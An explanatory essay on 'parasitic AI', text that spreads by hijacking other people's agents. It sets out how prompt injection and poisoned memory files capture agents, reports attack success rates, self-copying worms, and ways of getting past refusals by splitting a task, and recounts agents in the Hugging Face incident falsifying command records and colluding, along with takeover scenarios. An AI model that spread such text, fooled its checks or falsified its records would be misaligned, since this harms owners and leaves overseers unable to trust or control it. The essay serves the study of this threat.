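# What an AI without weights of its own could accomplish through the agents it hijacks

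## What a parasitic AI is and what limits it

A parasitic AI is a goal-directed pattern of text that runs only on AI agents belonging to other people. It consists of goals, instructions and notes, and has no weights (the stored numbers that make up a trained model) of its own. It has effects only when an AI agent that somebody deployed for another purpose acts on it, and that agent is called its host.

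Researchers have built simple parasitic AIs in laboratories since 2024. It is disputed whether such a text could also pursue a long-term goal through many hosts. The dispute is about its capability ceiling, which is the most it could accomplish given its hosts' models, permissions and memory.

A text has a goal, in the weak sense used here, if the agents that load it tend to act toward the same outcome. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026 about agents that copy themselves, uses the term "quasi-goals" to set aside the question of whether a language model can have goals at all.

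### How an agent works

A large language model takes in text and returns text. It keeps nothing between calls, so each call must include whatever information about the work so far the model needs.

A developer turns a model into an agent by putting a program around it, called a harness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the harness as the loop that calls the model and passes its requests to the right tools. The model writes a request, for instance to open a file or send a message, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text for the next call. This repeats until the task is finished. Code runs and files change in a separate environment called the sandbox, and a log outside the model records everything that happens.

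All of this text has to fit into the context window, the limited amount that a model can take into account at once. Standing instructions, conversation and tool results share this space. Even a window of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) fills up in a long run, as *Long-running Agents* points out, and the model's performance declines well before the window is full. When a session, one continuous run of an agent, ends, its context is lost. In a blog post that VentureBeat quotes, Anthropic wrote that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". The company compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no idea of what the last one did.

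Agents use text files to carry information from one session to the next. The clearest example is OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that became popular in late January 2026. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, the harness loads several files at the start of every session, including SOUL.md, which sets the agent's persona, tone and boundaries, and AGENTS.md, which holds its operating instructions. MEMORY.md stores lasting facts and decisions, and dated notes store the running detail. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* states that "there is no hidden state", so the model remembers only what somebody saved to disk. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, has much the same design. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* explains that a change to its SOUL.md takes effect at the next session, because the harness assembles the context at the start.

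Both the owner and the agent can edit these files. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which the harness loads the files, the model reasons over them and acts, and some of its actions change the files that the harness will load next time. This cycle lets an agent learn its owner's habits, but it also gives a parasite a way in.

### One hijacking in outline

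Unlike a conventional computer program, a language model does not keep its instructions apart from the data it processes. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) explains that the owner's request, a web page and a stranger's email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, so an instruction inside a document can carry the same authority as a command from the owner. Security researchers call planting such instructions prompt injection. The essay argues that current language-model technology cannot fix this, and that defenders should assume some planted instructions will get in.

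Suppose an agent that manages its owner's mail and files opens an email containing instructions from a stranger. The harness places the email in the context window. The model treats the instructions as part of its job, uses its tools to follow them, and saves them to its memory file. When the session ends, the email drops out of context. The next day the harness loads the memory file, and the instructions return as the agent's own notes, with nothing to show who sent them. If the agent has also copied them into a document or message that a second agent reads, the cycle can begin again there.

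A hijack lasts only if the agent saves the foreign content. *ZoneClaw* (2026), a study of attacks on the memory of OpenClaw-style agents, counts an attack as successful only if the agent itself writes the foreign content into persistent memory and later acts on it. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026) notes that OpenClaw can start work on a schedule, so a contaminated file may come back into use while the owner is away.

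Wang and colleagues measured both conditions on a live OpenClaw agent with real connections to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and a local file system. They tried 12 harmful scenarios, such as leaking financial data, on four leading models of early 2026. With clean files, the agents carried out the harmful action without asking for confirmation in an average of 24.6% of cases. With a poisoned memory file, identity file or skill (an add-on that extends what the agent can do), the average rose to between 64% and 74%. Depending on the model, 87.5% to 100% of the attempts to alter the memory file succeeded. The researchers wrote the injections by hand and sent them to the agent as prompts, so these figures apply once the agent is attending to such a text and don't measure how likely a stranger's email is to get that far.

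When Wang and colleagues told the agents to wait for the owner's approval before changing their own memory or identity files, successful injections fell from 87% to 5%, but the share of legitimate updates that went through also fell, from 100% to 13% or less on every model. As of late 2026, OpenClaw instead tracks where the content of memory files came from. It leaves files that it has recorded as untrusted out of the automatic context, and keeps untrusted material out of the background process that turns daily notes into long-term memory.

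### Small to copy, but in need of a model

*Personality Self-Replicators* estimates that the files that make one OpenClaw agent different from another total about 50 kilobytes. Anyone can download the rest of the software for free. A large model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte, about twenty million times as much. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, the agent's files would take a fraction of a second to upload, and the model would take more than nine days. AI companies also guard their weights, whereas text constantly passes through email, documents and chat.

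Fifty kilobytes of text needs a model to do its thinking. Discussions of the subject often confuse four things that differ in where the text gets that model.

A parasitic AI runs on the model of an existing agent. The agent's owner pays for the computing and has connected the accounts. An owner who notices the parasitic AI can stop it by cleaning out a file.

An agent can also set up its own server and run there. In the essay's harmless example, a user named Alice tells her agent, BobClaw, to make a copy of itself. BobClaw uses her account with a hosting company to create a server, installs OpenClaw there, copies its personality files across and starts the second instance. A runaway version of BobClaw would have to keep paying for its server and for access to a model through a company's API, the interface by which outside programs call the model. RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK's AI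 Security Institute published in April 2025, included this case under the label "API only", alongside its main subject, the copying of weights. Such an agent has to cover costs that a parasite leaves to its hosts, but it has no owner monitoring it. A parasite could also become independent in this way, since a hijacked agent with access to a payment card could in principle rent a server and copy itself there.

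In a third case, during 2025, some chatbot users carried "spiral personas", characters that spoke in mystical language, from one conversation to the next and passed them on to other people. Adele Lopez's essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* gave this phenomenon its name, which now causes confusion because these personas spread by persuading a human to copy and paste, whereas in the hijacking described above the agents do the copying with no person involved.

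Lastly, some worms bring a model with them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) describes one that breaks into computers and, where it finds a suitable graphics processor, installs an open-weight model (one whose weights anybody may download) to do its reasoning. In 15 seven-day trials on an isolated network of 33 machines, it copied itself to about 20 of them on average. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, similarly tested agents that broke into a machine and started a working copy of an open-weight model there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, copying the weights of a Qwen model instead of its own.

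The Toronto worm's makers also call it parasitic, because it runs on stolen computing power. No AI company can cut it off, because it never sends requests to one. But its model must be small enough to run on a single processor, and Guan and colleagues report that such models repeat attempts that have already failed and lose track of credentials they found earlier. A text-only parasite has nearly the opposite trade-off, since it may run on one of the best models on the market, but only for as long as the provider and the agent's owner allow it.

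### From Morris II to the agent networks of 2026

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) was the first well-known demonstration that text could spread in this way. Its worm, Morris II, was named after the program that disrupted the early internet in 1988. It targeted AI email assistants that use retrieval. Such an assistant stores incoming mail in a database and, when it drafts a message, fetches the stored items that seem most relevant and gives them to the model. A message from the attacker would go into the database automatically. Once the assistant fetched it for a later draft, the model would copy the attacker's text into the outgoing mail, together with private details from other messages, and the recipient's assistant would store it in turn.

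The defining property is that the text is a kind of fixed point, meaning that when the model processes the text, its output contains the text again. That output can then serve as the next assistant's input, so the process can repeat indefinitely.

The test used assistants that the researchers had written themselves. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it drew on 2,000 messages from 20 employees in the public email archive of the energy company Enron, and in one configuration about one generated email in five compromised a new assistant. According to the same review, nobody had to click on anything, but the software had to index, retrieve and process the hostile message on its own. The study showed that such a worm was feasible but did not observe one spreading through public email. Cohen and colleagues also built a filter that looks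 for suspicious similarity between the model's input and output. It caught every instance of the worm in their tests and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of harmless messages.

Morris II could do little besides write email. Later in 2024, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* extended the idea to systems in which several models pass messages to one another. A demonstration called AgentHopper then applied it to coding assistants, with the text both persisting in software repositories and spreading through them. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), the research paper behind the essay of the same name, surveys 36 attacks and demonstrations and counts three as AI worms, including AgentHopper. Only two of the 36, neither of them a worm, had what the paper regards as a genuine command channel within the prompts, through which an attacker could send new orders after the first injection. Most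 of the others followed the instructions in their original text or handed over to ordinary malware. A parasite with a long-term strategy would need some way to change course, and few of the attacks recorded up to January 2026 had one.

OpenClaw then provided a better environment for a parasitic AI. Wang and colleagues cite a count of more than 220,000 deployed instances, each with access to the accounts and files its owner had connected. Moltbook, a social network for such agents, gave them a public place to read and post, although outsiders could hardly tell whether a post came from an agent acting on its own or from a person steering or impersonating one. Yihao Zhang and colleagues described ClawWorm, a worm for these agents, in March 2026, and by May *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) was examining how worms could spread between agent platforms. In September, OpenAI reported self-copying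 prompt injections in simulated agents and saw no impact outside the simulation, according to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026).

The change in how the text is copied matters more than the growing numbers. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) observes that in retrieval-based worms the software stores the text word for word, so the architecture does much of the copying. In the paper's own experiments, agents took up an idea from ordinary messages and wrote it into their files themselves. A text that spreads this way can change to suit its surroundings, but it can also get garbled.

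### Three limits

A parasitic AI does everything with a host's model, under the host's permissions and from what the host can remember. By definition, these limit what it can do through a single host, but they may not limit a population of hosts in the same way. Let A₁ be the set of tasks that the first host could complete alone with the parasite's text loaded, A₂ the same for the second, and so on up to Aₙ. If the limits bind the population as tightly as they bind each member, the parasite can accomplish only tasks in the union of these sets, though it can repeat them many times, which is already harmful when the task is theft or spam. If the limits loosen when hosts work together, the parasite can also accomplish some tasks outside the union.

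The host model limits how well the parasite can think. No wording can give a weak model the judgment of a strong one. The model's training also affects how far it will cooperate. Using a poisoned memory file, Wang and colleagues got the harmful action from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 89% of cases and from the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 in 44%. The parasite can't control which model it runs on. When the owner switches to a newer model, the parasite's text in the agent's files runs on that model from the next session, and the new model may reason better or refuse to cooperate. It is unclear whether hosts that exchange notes can solve a problem that none of them can solve alone. Since many agents run on the same few models, they may all make the same mistake.

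Permissions are the tools, accounts, files and credentials that an owner has given to an agent, and they don't move with the text when it spreads to another agent. A copy that reaches a second host has the access granted by the second owner and none of the first's, unless the first host passes on a password or keeps working on the copy's behalf. Designs differ in how firmly they enforce this separation. OpenClaw keeps credentials outside the agent's workspace, but the workspace is only a default location, and the agent's tools can reach other parts of the machine unless they are sandboxed. Anthropic holds some credentials in a vault behind a proxy that calls the outside service, so the model can use a connected account without seeing the key. A hijacked agent could still misuse the account, but it could not give the key away. Whether a population of copies can combine its hosts' access therefore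 depends on what the hosts can do for one another, for instance when one is allowed to read what another is allowed to change.

Memory limits how much of a plan a hijacked agent can work with at once. Within a session, the agent can use only what fits in its context window. Between sessions, it keeps only what is saved in files, and the harness does not load all of that. By default, OpenClaw loads at most 20,000 characters from any one startup file and 60,000 from all of them together, with a small separate allowance for the owner's profile, and cuts off the rest. The parasite's text has to share that space with the host's real instructions. Anything longer must go into notes that the agent looks up when needed, or into a shared store outside the agents, such as a repository, wiki or message board, that several of them can read and write to.

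A shared store can hold a plan of any length, but each host still reads only part of it, does some work and leaves a written handoff for the next host, which may misread it or restate the goal slightly differently. The population is therefore limited by whether its hosts can keep a plan on course when none of them has ever seen all of it, and no longer by storage.

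## The case that it could do little more than a computer virus

The low-ceiling view holds that a parasitic AI would be a nuisance roughly like a computer virus, however many agents it hijacked. Much of the case comes from *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay that an AI safety researcher writing as eggsyntax published on the forum LessWrong on March 5, 2026. The essay calls agents that spread by copying their text files "not a likely existential threat", although eggsyntax takes AI risk in general seriously and supports a ban on superintelligent AI until somebody knows how to build it without unacceptable existential risk.

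The essay predicts harms that follow from the agents' tendency to persist and spread. To keep going, they would take resources from people through cryptocurrency scams and phishing. They would also use up computing power and produce spam and manipulative content. Criminals already do all of this, but agents could do more of it at lower cost. In the comments, eggsyntax put the chance of serious harm from such agents in 2026 at below 20%, not counting scams that people start.

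The essay compares such an AI to a computer virus, which also needs a host system and may exist to make money, cause mischief or merely survive. Viruses don't threaten civilization, but people lose money, time and trust because of them, and much of that loss comes from the effort of defending against them.

The rating is low partly because the copying takes so little skill. A model that could copy its own weights out of an AI company would be so capable that a takeover would be a real risk. Ordinary models can easily copy 50 kilobytes of text, so eggsyntax expects text-based replicators to appear sooner and do less damage. This is a good reason to expect the first ones to be weak, but it applies less to later ones, because the same text can run on a better model.

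Most of the agents in the essay run on servers they set up themselves, so the argument needs some adjustment before it applies to a parasitic AI. One commenter thought the tests that websites use to keep bots out would stop most agents from copying themselves at scale. A parasite avoids those tests, but the owners of its hosts can interfere with it.

### Five premises

With that adjustment, the low-ceiling argument has five premises, drawn from the essay, its comment thread and the ordinary limits on an agent:

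1. No host reasons better than its host model.
2. The parasite can't improve that model, because nothing that happens in a session changes the weights.
3. Each host can do only what its owner has allowed.
4. Hosts have other work to do, and they may refuse to help.
5. The companies that make the strongest models can cut off access to them.

If all five hold, a parasitic AI can do roughly what a dishonest person could do by controlling the same agents one at a time.

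The essay comes closest to stating the first premise when it says that such agents may improve only within the limits of the underlying models. It also says that in March 2026 only the most sophisticated models could work as long-running agents. A commenter added that these models are expensive to run. The owner of a parasite's host pays the bill and may notice if it suddenly rises.

Another commenter argued that a text-based replicator can rewrite its prompt at any time but probably can't do any useful fine-tuning (further training that changes a model's weights), because it would aim to run on the leading companies' models. *Persona self-replication experiment*, posted on LessWrong in April 2026, describes an exception in which a chatbot persona directed the fine-tuning of an unmodified GPT-4o. The resulting model kept the persona even without the original prompt, and the method also worked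 on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. A hijacked agent could attempt this only if its owner had given it access to a fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning would create a new model with the persona in its weights, but other hosts would still run the old model.

The evidence is mixed on whether a hijacked agent would refuse to do harm. A commenter who used an OpenClaw agent for complex research complained that it was passive, and that half the time it wouldn't do even what its owner wanted without checking in. The commenter also thought that anyone who deliberately set up an agent on a leading model to spread itself and do harm would fail, because the model would be unwilling even if it were able. But in Wang and colleagues' experiments, agents with a poisoned memory file, identity file or skill carried out most of the harmful actions without asking for confirmation. Those were single actions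 by agents already compromised, so they don't show that a hijacked agent would keep up a harmful project for weeks. They do show that an agent's normal caution is a poor guide to its behavior after a hijack.

The fifth premise depended on open-weight models being bad at long tasks, as eggsyntax believed they were in March 2026. If so, a long-running agent needed a model from one of a few companies, any of which could refuse to serve it. To refuse, a company has to recognize the agent's requests among the tens of trillions of tokens that providers process each day. A fixed phrase would be easy to search for, but eggsyntax expects successful agents to blend in. A parasite's requests are already somewhat hard to spot because they come from a paying customer's account and are mixed with that customer's real work. Closing the account would punish the victim, so the provider would do better to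 block the parasite's text or train its models to refuse it. One commenter expected open-weight models to match the leading models of March within six to nine months. That period ends in December 2026, so the premise is weaker now than when eggsyntax relied on it.

### From one host to all of them

The premises about reasoning, learning and permissions are nearly beyond dispute when they describe a single host. The conclusion, however, is about everything a parasitic AI could do through all its hosts, and for that each of the three has to hold in a stronger form:

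- Hosts that exchange notes must be unable to solve problems that defeat each of them alone.
- Written records must be a poor substitute for learning in the weights.
- One host's access must not become more useful when another host has different access.

If these stronger claims are true, the population can accomplish only tasks that at least one of its hosts could do alone. *Personality Self-Replicators* doesn't defend these claims. One commenter objected that replicators, like people, might achieve more as a group than studying them individually would suggest. eggsyntax replied that the comment was interesting and urged the commenter to turn it into a full post.

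How much protection refusals give depends on how many hosts a task needs. Suppose that each of 300 hosts has a 1% chance of agreeing to a harmful request, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, so refusals give little protection against a task that any single host could carry out. If a task needs ten particular hosts, one after another, and each has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Refusals would therefore obstruct a long plan much more than a simple theft, unless another host could take over whenever one refused. Assuming independence also overstates the parasite's chances in the first case, because many agents run on the same model, and a request that fails with one of them will often fail with the rest.

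A provider that recognizes the text can cut off access by blocking it in every agent that uses its models, which no individual owner can do. Copies running on another company's models would continue, however, and eggsyntax agrees that shutting such agents down gets much harder once they run on a diverse enough set of models. A commenter compared half-measures to an unfinished course of antibiotics, because removing most of the replicators and then stopping leaves behind the ones best able to survive the intervention.

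### Adaptation within the limits of the model

The essay qualifies the comparison with viruses, because an agent can look for a way around an unexpected obstacle, while a virus copies itself easily but can't adapt its behavior. Agents can also improve through selection. They change their own files as they work, sometimes just by adding a note, and the versions that spread best become more common, so eggsyntax expects the survivors to become better at spreading and more inclined to do it over time. Unlike animals, agents can also split and combine freely, so a useful change in one lineage can end up in another.

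Selection can't produce a better model, so the limit the essay describes rises only when owners upgrade their agents. In eggsyntax's view, the threat becomes more serious as models improve, and in the long run it may merge with the broader threat of rogue models. Even if a parasite could do little in early 2026, the same text could therefore do much more a few years later.

Selection may also favor parasites that do little besides copy themselves. One commenter considered an agent with one unit of the cryptocurrency ether, which the commenter estimated would buy about 500 million tokens of model use. The agent could give all of it to one copy or divide it equally among 100. Agents are bad at keeping control of their money, and a thief who emptied the single copy's wallet would end the line. With 100 copies, 99 would survive the same theft. Biologists call this second strategy, producing many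 offspring with little invested in each, r-selection. A parasite has no wallet, but it faces a similar choice because an owner may remove it from any host at any time. Text that uses its hosts mainly to make copies could then crowd out text that uses them for a long-term plan. The commenter gave this example after eggsyntax had suggested that the environment could also support slower strategies with more invested in each copy, perhaps at a later stage. In reply, eggsyntax called it an excellent point.

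### What a virus can cost

The essay uses Emotet to show that a limited threat can still be expensive. Emotet was a malicious program that joined infected computers into a network under criminal control. Criminals increasingly used the network to install other malware, including ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In 2017 they used it against a school district in North Carolina. Nextgov's *Justice Notches Major Win with Global Botnet Takedown* (2021) reports that the district's network was down for weeks and that the damage and repairs cost $1.4 million.

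The Emotet malware infected more than 1.6 million computers and caused hundreds of millions of dollars in damage worldwide, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. Ukrainian police estimated the damage at $2.5 billion, according to ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of Emotet's infrastructure, according to Eurojust and Europol's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). They replaced the malware on its servers with files that stopped infected computers from communicating with the network. eggsyntax notes that Emotet was spreading again within a year.

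Emotet did all this without a language model. It gave criminals a way into many computers, and the criminals did the planning. A parasitic AI that could only open its hosts' accounts to criminals might cause the same kind of damage.

The most destructive worms cost even more. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimate that two worms of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, did about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively. They think that worst-case versions, with modest changes to the code, could have done about $100 billion. Both worms relied on a rare kind of attack code, developed by the US National Security Agency and then leaked, that spread without any action by the user and took extensive control of each machine. A parasite's text doesn't provide these abilities, and an ordinary hijack gives it only the host's permissions. These figures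 are therefore a poor forecast for a parasitic AI, but they show how much damage software can do without any strategy.

### Outside experts on the self-copying studies of 2026

Several security experts reacted to the year's demonstrations of self-copying AI much as eggsyntax did. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence called Palisade Research's result a warning, but probably less urgent than ransomware, stolen passwords and other ordinary attacks. He was more worried about criminals using agents to speed up methods they already know. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School described the system as "a worm with a planner attached". He thought what was new was the rate of progress, with the success rate for Anthropic's models rising from 6% to 81% within a year.

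The Toronto worm got a similar reception. In Live Science's *You can't patch your way out of it* (2026), Michael Agee of Trinity Washington University called it "at best a lab-based proof of concept". The test network contained many deliberately vulnerable machines with no active defenses. He thought even basic monitoring could have flagged some of the worm's activity. Bob Hutchins of Lipscomb University said that prompt updates, strong passwords and multifactor authentication still help. Tom Vazdar of the Open Institute of Technology disagreed, because a worm that reasons can look for another weakness when somebody fixes the first. In Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns*, David Lie of the University of Toronto called the study a "wake-up call" but added that defenders can use AI to find and fix the same weaknesses.

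Both studies concerned worms that copy a model's weights, so the experts' reasons for calm apply only partly to a parasite made of text. Watkins stressed how hard it is to move a full model. Palisade's agent transferred about 119 gigabytes, but a text-only parasite would cause no such surge in traffic. Agee expected monitoring to catch network scanning and break-ins, but the parasite wouldn't need either, because it can arrive in a message that the agent is supposed to read. Software updates and strong passwords do little to stop such messages.

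Their view that the danger lies in familiar crimes with people behind them applies better to a parasitic AI. Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, said in the eNCA interview *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026) that his worm can replicate once it is running, but a human launches it. He also expects autonomous attacks to reach targets that human attackers never had time for, such as a corner coffee shop or a rarely used laptop in a basement. For the same reason, a parasitic AI would have many more victims, even if it could do nothing to any of them that an ordinary criminal couldn't.

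## The case that many hosts together could do what none could alone

On the high-ceiling view, hosts working together could do things that none could do alone, so the limits on a single host are a poor guide to what a parasitic AI with thousands of hosts could do. Nobody seems to have set out this view in full for a parasitic AI. Its premises come from writing about other subjects, such as teams of legitimate agents, human organizations, or the agents being tested at OpenAI that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

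Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind come closest to making this case in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They ask whether artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear in a network of agents none of which has it. They argue that such a network gets around "limited context windows, specialised training data, or constrained tool access" by dividing the work. These are nearly the same as the three limits on a parasitic AI. They would recognize the change when the network can routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, which are the tasks outside the union of A₁ to Aₙ.

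These agents can find one another through standard protocols, and their owners want them to cooperate. A parasitic AI would need similar cooperation from agents whose owners want them to do something else.

### What a population could have that a host lacks

The first premise is that written records can replace memory. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies populations of AI agents, points out in *AI: the swarm is here* (2026) that a bureaucracy remembers through documents, procedures and roles rather than through any one person's mind. A host that reads what earlier hosts wrote could likewise start where they stopped. One commenter on *Adaptive agentic worms are here*, a 2026 LessWrong post, called swarms "a hacky workaround" for the inability of current models to keep learning, because the agents' notes and surroundings can improve while their weights stay the same. Another compared this to human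 history, in which people achieved far more through culture and technology without much change in the brain.

A third commenter objected that a brain is nothing like a frozen set of weights, since people learn a great deal in a lifetime. The objection has some force, because someone who has practiced a skill no longer needs the manual, while a host has to reread it every session, using up part of its context window. Records can therefore replace memory best when the lesson is short and easy to put into words.

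Hosts could also divide the work. Tomašev and colleagues describe four agents producing a financial report. One coordinates, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyze the trend. None of the four could produce the report alone, but a single agent with all the same tools might. The example therefore shows that a team can make up for tools its members lack. It doesn't show whether a team can reason better than its best member.

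A parasitic AI might have no coordinator. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes how roles could arise without one. Agents that share a task queue, a codebase or limited computing power interfere with one another when they all do the same thing, so each gains by doing something different. In the paper's model, better message routing or a less noisy channel can cause a population to organize without any change in the individual agents, so testing them individually would miss the shift. The number of roles a population can sustain also depends on how capable its members are, so crude agents can sustain "a coder and a reviewer, not an organization".

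Dividing the work may also weaken the protection that refusals give against plans that need many hosts, because that protection depends on each host seeing that it is being asked for something harmful. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 got around refusals in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group had Claude break the work into subtasks that looked harmless and then had other Claude agents carry them out. If each of ten hosts sees only a harmless-looking piece and has a 99.9% chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%, compared with 35% when each has a 90% chance. However, people directed the GTG-1002 campaign, whereas in a parasitic AI one of the hosts would have to divide up the plan, and that host would see the most reason to refuse.

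The case assumes that hosts can pool the access their owners have given them. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to pass each task to whichever agent has the right tools. Baronchelli writes that in the attack on Hugging Face, once one agent had found a way in, others could use it. Anderson mentions tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub that other agents had created. In both cases the agents shared access they had taken or set up themselves, whereas hosts would mostly have access granted by separate owners, often with safeguards against sharing it.

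The fourth premise, that a parasite improves whenever its hosts' models do, is the least controversial, and eggsyntax accepts it too. One commenter on *Adaptive agentic worms are here* imagined a model that prioritized spreading a message over spreading its own weights. Such a model might achieve its goal by copying the message into a different model's context. This kind of goal is unaffected by a change of model unless the new model refuses to cooperate.

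An upgrade to the hosts' models also doesn't settle whether a group can do what no single host could. It lets each host do more tasks alone, which is consistent with the low ceiling. It would support the high ceiling only if better models also worked better together, as the theoretical work on roles suggests they might.

Finally, organizations already seem to pursue plans that no member fully knows. In Baronchelli's comparisons, an ant colony solves problems that no ant understands, a market combines information that no single trader has, and a scientific community builds knowledge that no individual could reproduce. On this view, a group of agents might store its strategy "across agents and artefacts, with no single trace containing the whole".

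These comparisons support the premise to different degrees. A market sets prices without aiming at anything, and ants rely on behavior that evolved over millions of years. A bureaucracy comes closer to what a parasitic AI would need, because it can carry out a policy for decades while its staff come and go. But some of the staff usually know what the policy is for and can correct colleagues who misunderstand it. Each host of a parasitic AI might know only the goal and a few recent steps, and nobody would be able to check the work as a whole.

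### Navigators, notebooks and committees

The idea that thinking can take place in a group, or partly outside the head, is much older than AI agents. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) developed this idea, known as distributed cognition, by studying the team that navigated a US Navy ship. Near land, about five people determined the ship's position every few minutes. Some took bearings on landmarks, and others recorded the bearings and plotted them on a chart. Hutchins treats the whole team, with its instruments, as one computing system in which information moves from a sighting to a spoken number to a pencil line. He concludes that a group's cognitive properties depend on how it is organized and cannot be predicted from knowledge of its members alone.

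Much of the team's ability came from its tools. A chart contains work that other people did long before, so a person using one can quickly do what would be very hard without it. This is probably the best argument that a shared store could improve what hosts can do as well as what they remember, since one host could work out a method and leave it for weaker ones. The way team members shared knowledge also made the system "very robust in the face of individual component failure", according to a passage from Hutchins quoted in AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*.

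Hutchins notes that groups don't always do better than individuals, and when he simulated communities of simple neural networks, more communication did not always help. His navigators also had advantages that hijacked agents lack. The Navy had trained them and given them ranks and roles. Senior members understood the juniors' jobs well enough to notice mistakes, and everyone had reason to trust the numbers they received. A hijacked agent has a different job to do for its owner. It may be unable to tell who wrote a message, and the agent it depends on could disappear as soon as an owner cleans out a file.

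Similarity between the agents might make up for some of this. Tomašev and colleagues argue that copies of one model would have fewer conflicting aims than a group of people, and that a coordinating agent could talk to every member directly, without layers of management. But Anthropic reported in August 2026 that agents cooperate well when they treat one another as tools, with well-defined requests and results, and have trouble working with long-lived peers when there is no clear hierarchy. Hosts that met through a message board would often be in the second situation.

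In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of whatever he needs to remember. To visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, reads that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook plays the same role for Otto that memory plays for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They then imagine a Twin Otto who is physically identical but once wrote "51st Street" by mistake. He goes to the wrong street, and the only relevant difference between the two men is in their notebooks.

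A poisoned memory file has much the same effect. Two agents can run on the same model and behave differently because someone changed a line in one agent's notes. The example helps explain how a hijacked agent can have a goal that isn't anywhere in its weights.

"The Extended Mind" gives less support to the idea that many hosts together could accomplish a great deal. Clark and Chalmers argue about what should count as part of a mind, and their argument doesn't require a notebook to work as well as a healthy memory. They also require a reliable connection, meaning the resource is generally there when needed. A memory file that loads at the start of every session meets this requirement fairly easily, but a public message board that strangers can edit, and that a host might consult once a week, does not.

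Christian List and Philip Pettit's work on group agency goes a step beyond both, to groups that have aims of their own. Tomašev and colleagues cite their 2011 book for the claim that a group can have something like beliefs and goals that differ from those of its members. A standard kind of example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a panel of three will hire a candidate only if the candidate is both qualified and affordable:

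| | Qualified? | Affordable? | Hire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on the two questions separately and follows the results, it hires someone two of its three members would have rejected. The procedure produces this decision, and knowing what most members want isn't enough to predict it.

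This matters for refusals, because hosts that each approve one step could together carry out a plan that most of them would reject as a whole. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) make the related point about AI safety in general that well-behaved agents don't necessarily form a well-behaved group. But the hiring panel is no cleverer than its members, and it may have hired the wrong person. Its members also all follow a set procedure, whereas a parasitic AI would have to supply the procedure in its text and get hosts to stick to it when they have other work to do.

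### After the attack on Hugging Face

The events of summer 2026 made the high-ceiling view more prominent. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack for the research group METR, decided it was more serious than she had first thought. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that she had not known how many agents took part or how many message boards they created. She also learned that some agents had ended their own runs early to help the others, and that agents had falsified records of the commands they ran. She wrote that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

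Cotra's takeover scenario begins inside an AI company, where agents set up a hidden deployment, bring newer and more capable models into the group, and weaken the systems meant to detect them. As the company hands over more of its work, the group gains control of the company and of the AI it develops next. Cotra thought that agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months. Once governments and armies depended on such systems, she argued, the group might be able to seize power by force. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) replies that this last step is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) classes infiltration of an organization from within, which Cotra's scenario depends on, as still hypothetical. It puts full escape in the same category, and separates both from break-ins and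 breakouts, which have already happened.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact, saw the incident more as confirmation of an earlier warning. Writing for the foundation, Anderson cites a 2025 report that warned that groups of agents could develop dangerous capabilities or goals that no individual member has. Anderson argues that agents that are safe individually are often not safe as a group, and that when one copy of a model starts to misbehave in some situation, other copies are likely to do the same.

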